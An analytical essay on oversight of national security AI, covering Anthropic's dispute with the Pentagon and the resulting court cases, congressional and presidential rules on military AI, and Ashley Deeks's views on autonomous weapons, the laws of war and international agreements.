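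Anthropic would not give up its two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI is too unreliable to run weapons without endangering troops and civilians, and that surveillance law does not account for what AI can do (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He did not refuse military work in general. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that the department already used Claude extensively, for example in intelligence analysis.

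The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide how the military uses its tools. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* describes an argument in which Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help stop a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States. People familiar with the administration say Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view say the company had made an offer on missile defence.

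Rozenshtein sympathized with the principle that the military should make these decisions, but he thought the government could have declined Anthropic's terms and bought elsewhere. Instead, at the end of February, President Trump banned Anthropic's products from government systems, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon also signed a contract with OpenAI, according to Brookings.

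Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The California judge sided with the company later that month. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*). In August the California court found that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

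Anthropic lost the Washington case, which concerned a parallel designation under a different statute. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. In the majority's view, the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work.

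On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

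Handrinos's account of the Carnegie Mellon lecture, published about a month after the designation, still lists technology companies among Deeks's checks and does not mention Anthropic. In 2025, Patel had doubted that the companies would restrain the government at all, since AI companies were pushing for military adoption and warning against regulation. Anthropic's refusal counts against that prediction, and it made public a disagreement that might otherwise have stayed inside a contract negotiation. But Anthropic's limits did not bind the Pentagon, which had another supplier within days. Rozenshtein suggested that OpenAI might be relying in good faith on the Pentagon's autonomous-weapons guidelines, which the department can rewrite.

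A refusal by one company therefore does little unless its rivals also refuse or its product is hard to replace. It is also an odd democratic check, because no voter chose Amodei's two limits. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026) objects to leaving such rules to ad hoc bargaining, and Deeks also prefers a statute. The California ruling shows that courts can restrain the executive without looking into either black box. The judge had to decide whether the government had punished a critic, which did not require knowing how Claude works.

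### What Congress and the White House have done

Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI well before Deeks's book came out, and she recommended the commission's reports to the webinar audience in 2022. Congress's more recent rules on national security AI have come mostly through the annual defence authorization acts. The act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. This requirement is similar in purpose to Deeks's notification proposal, but it covers the one category that she thinks already gets too much attention.

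The fiscal 2026 act deals heavily with security. Section 1512 orders a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI models, and section 1513 orders security standards that will become requirements in procurement contracts, according to an article in Lawfare. Tech Policy Press reports that the act also creates a steering committee on artificial general intelligence and bars intelligence agencies from using the Chinese model DeepSeek. It welcomed the act's first rules on how those agencies acquire and deploy AI. The first status report on section 1513 was due in mid-June 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* cited the passing of that deadline to argue that whether such a law matters depends on work done quietly inside the executive branch.

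Bills introduced in 2026 are closer to Deeks's concerns. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive would then cover software that draws up target lists, even if a human fires the weapon. Five senators introduced military AI bills in May and June, and Just Security called the bills one of the first serious efforts in Congress to establish safeguards in this area.

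President Trump has moved faster, signing *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) in June 2026 to replace the Biden administration's memorandum of October 2024. The Biden memorandum required agencies to inventory their high-impact AI systems every year, and Patel had hoped to build on it by having them publish unclassified summaries. The new memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and set the same deadline for a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. It also called for a classified annex.

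Several of the memorandum's provisions seem to be a response to the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. A supplier could still refuse to sign a contract, but it would have much less power to object once the military was using its product.

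Commentators disagree about the memorandum. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more careful approach than in 2025. Klare has a point about testing, since the memorandum requires agencies to evaluate and verify their systems. It also holds commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. But it does not adopt Deeks's proposal to require the president's approval for high-risk uses. An agency head who exempts a company from the contract rules must report the exemption to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require anyone to tell Congress.

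## Whether weapons can follow the law and states can agree on limits

Overseers would have less to do if autonomous weapons reliably obeyed the law of armed conflict, or if states agreed not to build the most dangerous ones. Deeks has talked about both possibilities since 2019. She thinks it is very hard to make weapons that reliably follow the law with present methods, and she expects little from treaties.

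### The rules and the three camps

The law of armed conflict already covers militaries that use AI, but Deeks told UVA Law's podcast that such old rules are getting harder to apply to new tools. She relied on three of these rules, including distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires an attacker to tell civilians apart from military objectives and aim only at the latter. Proportionality forbids attacking a lawful target if the harm to surrounding civilians and civilian property would be excessive relative to the military advantage the attacker expects. Destroying a large munitions depot may justify a risk to the house next door that destroying one parked truck would not.

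Her third rule, Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. As Deeks described the American position, a military can lawfully deploy a system only if it is confident the system can comply with distinction and proportionality.

AI makes this review harder. Lawyers reviewing an artillery shell can find out how large its blast is. If they cannot learn why a trained system picked the right targets in tests, they have less reason to expect the same results in another city or against another enemy. The rule also does not specify how confident the lawyers must be.

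In 2019 Deeks saw three camps in the debate about lethal autonomous weapon systems. One, supported by campaign groups, wanted to ban them. The second, made up of nervous states, wanted rules on which kinds of autonomy are acceptable. These states might allow a ship to shoot down incoming missiles on its own, for example, because the platform is fixed and the target is clear. The third, the United States and probably Russia, thought the existing laws of war were sufficient, though she said they might accept some non-binding norms about human control.

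### Rozenshtein's self-driving cars

Rozenshtein put the optimistic case to Deeks in 2025. He said that a government lawyer wants the government to follow the rules and might be relieved to see a machine take over from a person. He argued that predictions that a task was too difficult or too vague for AI have generally been wrong. Waymo's self-driving cars, which anyone can ride in San Francisco, are by his account at least an order of magnitude safer than human drivers. He suggested that with enough data, including data on targeting under the laws of war, engineers could perhaps train a model to match or beat a human targeter, and that the model would keep improving while the human might not.

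He then argued that caution can also kill people. If one bad Waymo accident delays self-driving cars, people will die in the meantime because "humans are horrible drivers." A lawyer might similarly worry that caution could lead to deaths in war.

Deeks recognised this as largely the US government's argument against a new treaty on autonomous weapons. She added in its support that a machine does not get tired and has not just seen a friend die. She told Rozenshtein and colleagues that the argument was "a reasonable one", since nobody knows whether the systems could reach that standard. This is a reason not to ban the weapons in advance, but it does not show that any existing system is good enough to use. Deeks doubted that engineers could meet that standard soon.

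### The speed-limit experiment

To explain her doubts, she described an experiment with speeding tickets. Lisa Shay and John Nelson of West Point, the US military academy, ran it with Greg Conti and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog. Hartzog and Conti presented the paper, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, at Stanford in April 2013, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

The researchers chose a speed limit because few laws are simpler. A sensor recorded one car's speed over an hour-long commute. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* explains that 52 programmers, working separately, then each wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013).

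Deeks said the researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and another its intent, and gave the remaining group a detailed specification. A computer scientist and an attorney had checked the specification for accuracy. (Ars Technica describes the groups differently, with a written specification for one and an additional spoken briefing for another.)

The driver rarely exceeded the limit of 55 miles per hour, and never by more than 10. *Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) reports that the "letter of the law" group still issued 498 tickets for the 66-minute drive, while the "intent" group issued one. Individual programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. All these tickets were for the same car on the same trip, though Deeks remembered the programs as judging a group of drivers.

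The student programmers had the same speed data but disagreed about what counts as one offence. A police officer with a speed gun catches a driver once, but a sensor takes readings continuously, and a statute written for police officers does not specify whether a hundred consecutive readings are one offence or a hundred. The students also had to decide whether three seconds of speeding deserved the same ticket as three minutes, and whether the weather mattered. Hills pushed the car over the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control to it. Most officers would have ignored that, since they usually tolerate an extra five or ten miles per hour. When the researchers asked, the students overwhelmingly said they would not want such systems to monitor their own driving.

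Deeks thinks the experiment shows how many decisions go into coding even a very definite law. Proportionality is much less definite. A programmer would need to decide how to estimate the number of civilians in a building, what a given target is worth, and how much harm is too much for a target of that value. She concluded that it will be very hard to build an autonomous system that a military could confidently expect to comply with the laws of war. Those laws are also only a small part of the applicable law, which includes constitutional and statutory rules.

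This is good evidence about hand-written rules but weaker against Rozenshtein, whose targeting model would learn from examples. Nobody would have to write down when one offence ends and the next begins, but somebody would still have to label the examples. If military lawyers disagree about which past strikes were proportionate, the model will learn from their disagreement, or from the opinion of whoever did the labelling. An auditor could find the mistake in a student's program by reading it, but the same mistake in a trained model would be spread across thousands of labels and very hard to see.

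The experiment also had no human comparison. Fifty-two police officers might also have disagreed about that commute, as 52 commanders might about an airstrike. Once written, a program at least treats every driver the same way. The researchers thought that legislators or police could reduce the variation with a careful specification and rigorous testing.

Rozenshtein's car comparison has a different weakness. Everyone can recognise a crash, so a company can count crashes per million miles and compare them with those of human drivers, but after an airstrike the attacker may never find out who was in the building. Deeks made a similar point in 2019 about released detainees. An enemy will also try to deceive a targeting system, while other drivers seldom try to deceive a Waymo. And people will make their car journeys anyway, whereas a military with a more precise weapon might strike more often,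 so civilian deaths could rise even if each strike became safer.

Deeks told Rozenshtein that "we should never say never" about such systems. She suggested that a military could "geofence" a weapon, confining it to places where it was confident there were no civilians. This would avoid much of the problem, because the weapon would not have to distinguish civilians from fighters, and proportionality matters less when there are few civilians to harm. South Korea already had something similar in 2019, she said. Its systems near the northern border could detect targets and could have fired on them automatically, but it had left that function switched off. Geofencing works best at sea or in a closed border zone. It would be little use in a city, and even a battlefield without civilians may contain soldiers who are trying to surrender, whom the law also protects.

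She has been more interested in software that advises a human. In *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022), a post for West Point's Articles of War website, she wrote that such tools might predict a person's legal status, whether someone is holding a weapon in a hostile pose, or whether an attack would be proportional. The human can still reject the prediction, but the disagreement about what "proportional" means will still be in the software. On the UVA podcast she imagined a lawyer and a computer scientist sitting side by side, writing the code together. The speeding experiment is a fair argument for that arrangement, since its programmers had no legal training.

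### Nuclear weapons or cyber operations

If states agreed in advance not to use AI for certain purposes, Deeks said, the double black box at home would shrink because there would be fewer secret systems to oversee. She found it striking that people who hope for such agreements usually start from nuclear weapons. They argue that since the United States and the Soviet Union managed to restrict those weapons and verify the restrictions, today's powers should be able to do the same for AI.

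Deeks thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons fails for practical reasons. Nuclear weapons are hard to make, governments build them, they have little civilian use, and inspectors can count them. AI is the opposite in each respect. Her January 2023 *Year Ahead* piece for Articles of War adds political reasons. The threat from AI seems less tangible and "for now, less existential". The leading AI states do not see themselves as equally placed, as the two Cold War superpowers did, so a limit that suits one may seem to put another at a disadvantage. They also guard their AI tools closely. To find out whether a drone could choose its own targets, an inspector might have to examine its software, which a government could change after the inspector left.

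Deeks compares AI to cyber operations, where states have tried for years to agree on rules and have made what she calls "pretty modest and pretty non-linear" progress. In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (2023), she predicts similar progress on AI. She argues that without an international crisis, a global agreement on acceptable uses will be very difficult to reach, and much of the work will happen inside individual countries.

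She does expect states to treat AI as they have treated cyber operations, broadly agreeing that existing international law applies but arguing about how. She also expects large groups of states to adopt vague, nonbinding norms. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, discussed a declaration on military AI that April. Under the declaration, states should review their systems for legality, make them auditable, reduce unintended bias and keep appropriate human judgment. CNAS considers the broad wording a strength because many countries could easily agree to it, but it also lets a state sign without changing much.

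Deeks expects more specific rules to come from small groups such as NATO or the Five Eyes intelligence partners, for example on testing and which senior officials must approve a system. She has good reason to value allies as a check on the United States, but they will work in private, so the American public might not learn what the rules are or whether anyone follows them.

Governments will also act alone by publishing their own policies, as they have on cyber operations, and may impose sanctions or bring criminal charges against those who misuse AI. In her 2023 paper, Deeks adds espionage and covert action to slow an adversary down. Charges and sanctions may transfer less well from cyber operations to AI than she suggests. A prosecutor can charge a foreign hacker with breaking into a computer, but it is less clear what the charge would be against an engineer whose weapon selected a target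 badly. Covert action against foreign AI would also give Congress another secret programme to oversee.

The best case for the nuclear analogy is that Cold War history suggests fear can overcome distrust, which does not require AI to resemble a warhead. Deeks told Rozenshtein that distrust among the permanent members of the Security Council and states such as Israel, Iran and North Korea now prevents serious regulation, but Washington and Moscow signed their nuclear agreements while they deeply distrusted each other. She also argued that AI is less frightening than nuclear weapons, but she qualified this with "for now", and AI has become much more capable since she wrote that.

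States can also ban weapons made from materials or technology with civilian uses. Private companies make many of the chemicals that go into chemical weapons, but most states have banned the weapons and accepted inspections. CNAS concedes that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and that states are unlikely to ban all its military uses, but thinks they might regulate or prohibit some.

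In *Year Ahead*, Deeks wrote that the United States, Russia and China might agree to keep autonomous tools out of a few very narrow areas, such as nuclear command and control. Presidents Biden and Xi came close in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But their statement included no inspections, and Russia was not part of it. Such a promise is easiest to make when each side already wants humans to make the decision. Targeting software is different, because a military that gives it up may lose an advantage and cannot easily tell whether its rival has given it up too. The cyber comparison seems to me more accurate for targeting software.

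### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that has produced rules on landmines, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In 2019 Deeks thought it "pretty unlikely" that they would agree on a binding new treaty, and said that any agreement on AI generally was "many, many years away".

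Later that year the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. These are the vague, non-binding norms Deeks expected. In 2023 the members asked their expert group to draft elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report to a review conference in 2026. Even if they agree on those elements by the end of 2026, they would still have to negotiate a treaty. Handrinos reports that Deeks, speaking at Carnegie Mellon in the spring of 2026, was still sceptical of international agreements because limits on AI are so hard to enforce, although she said that the UN Charter and the laws of armed conflict would continue to matter.

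Supporters of a treaty could also work through the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia among those against. A large group of states could write a treaty without waiting for the others, as happened with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Such a treaty would not refute Deeks's forecast, which concerns agreements that include the major military powers. If those three countries stayed out of this treaty as well, it might put some pressure on American allies who had signed, but it would not remove any systems from the Pentagon's own black box.
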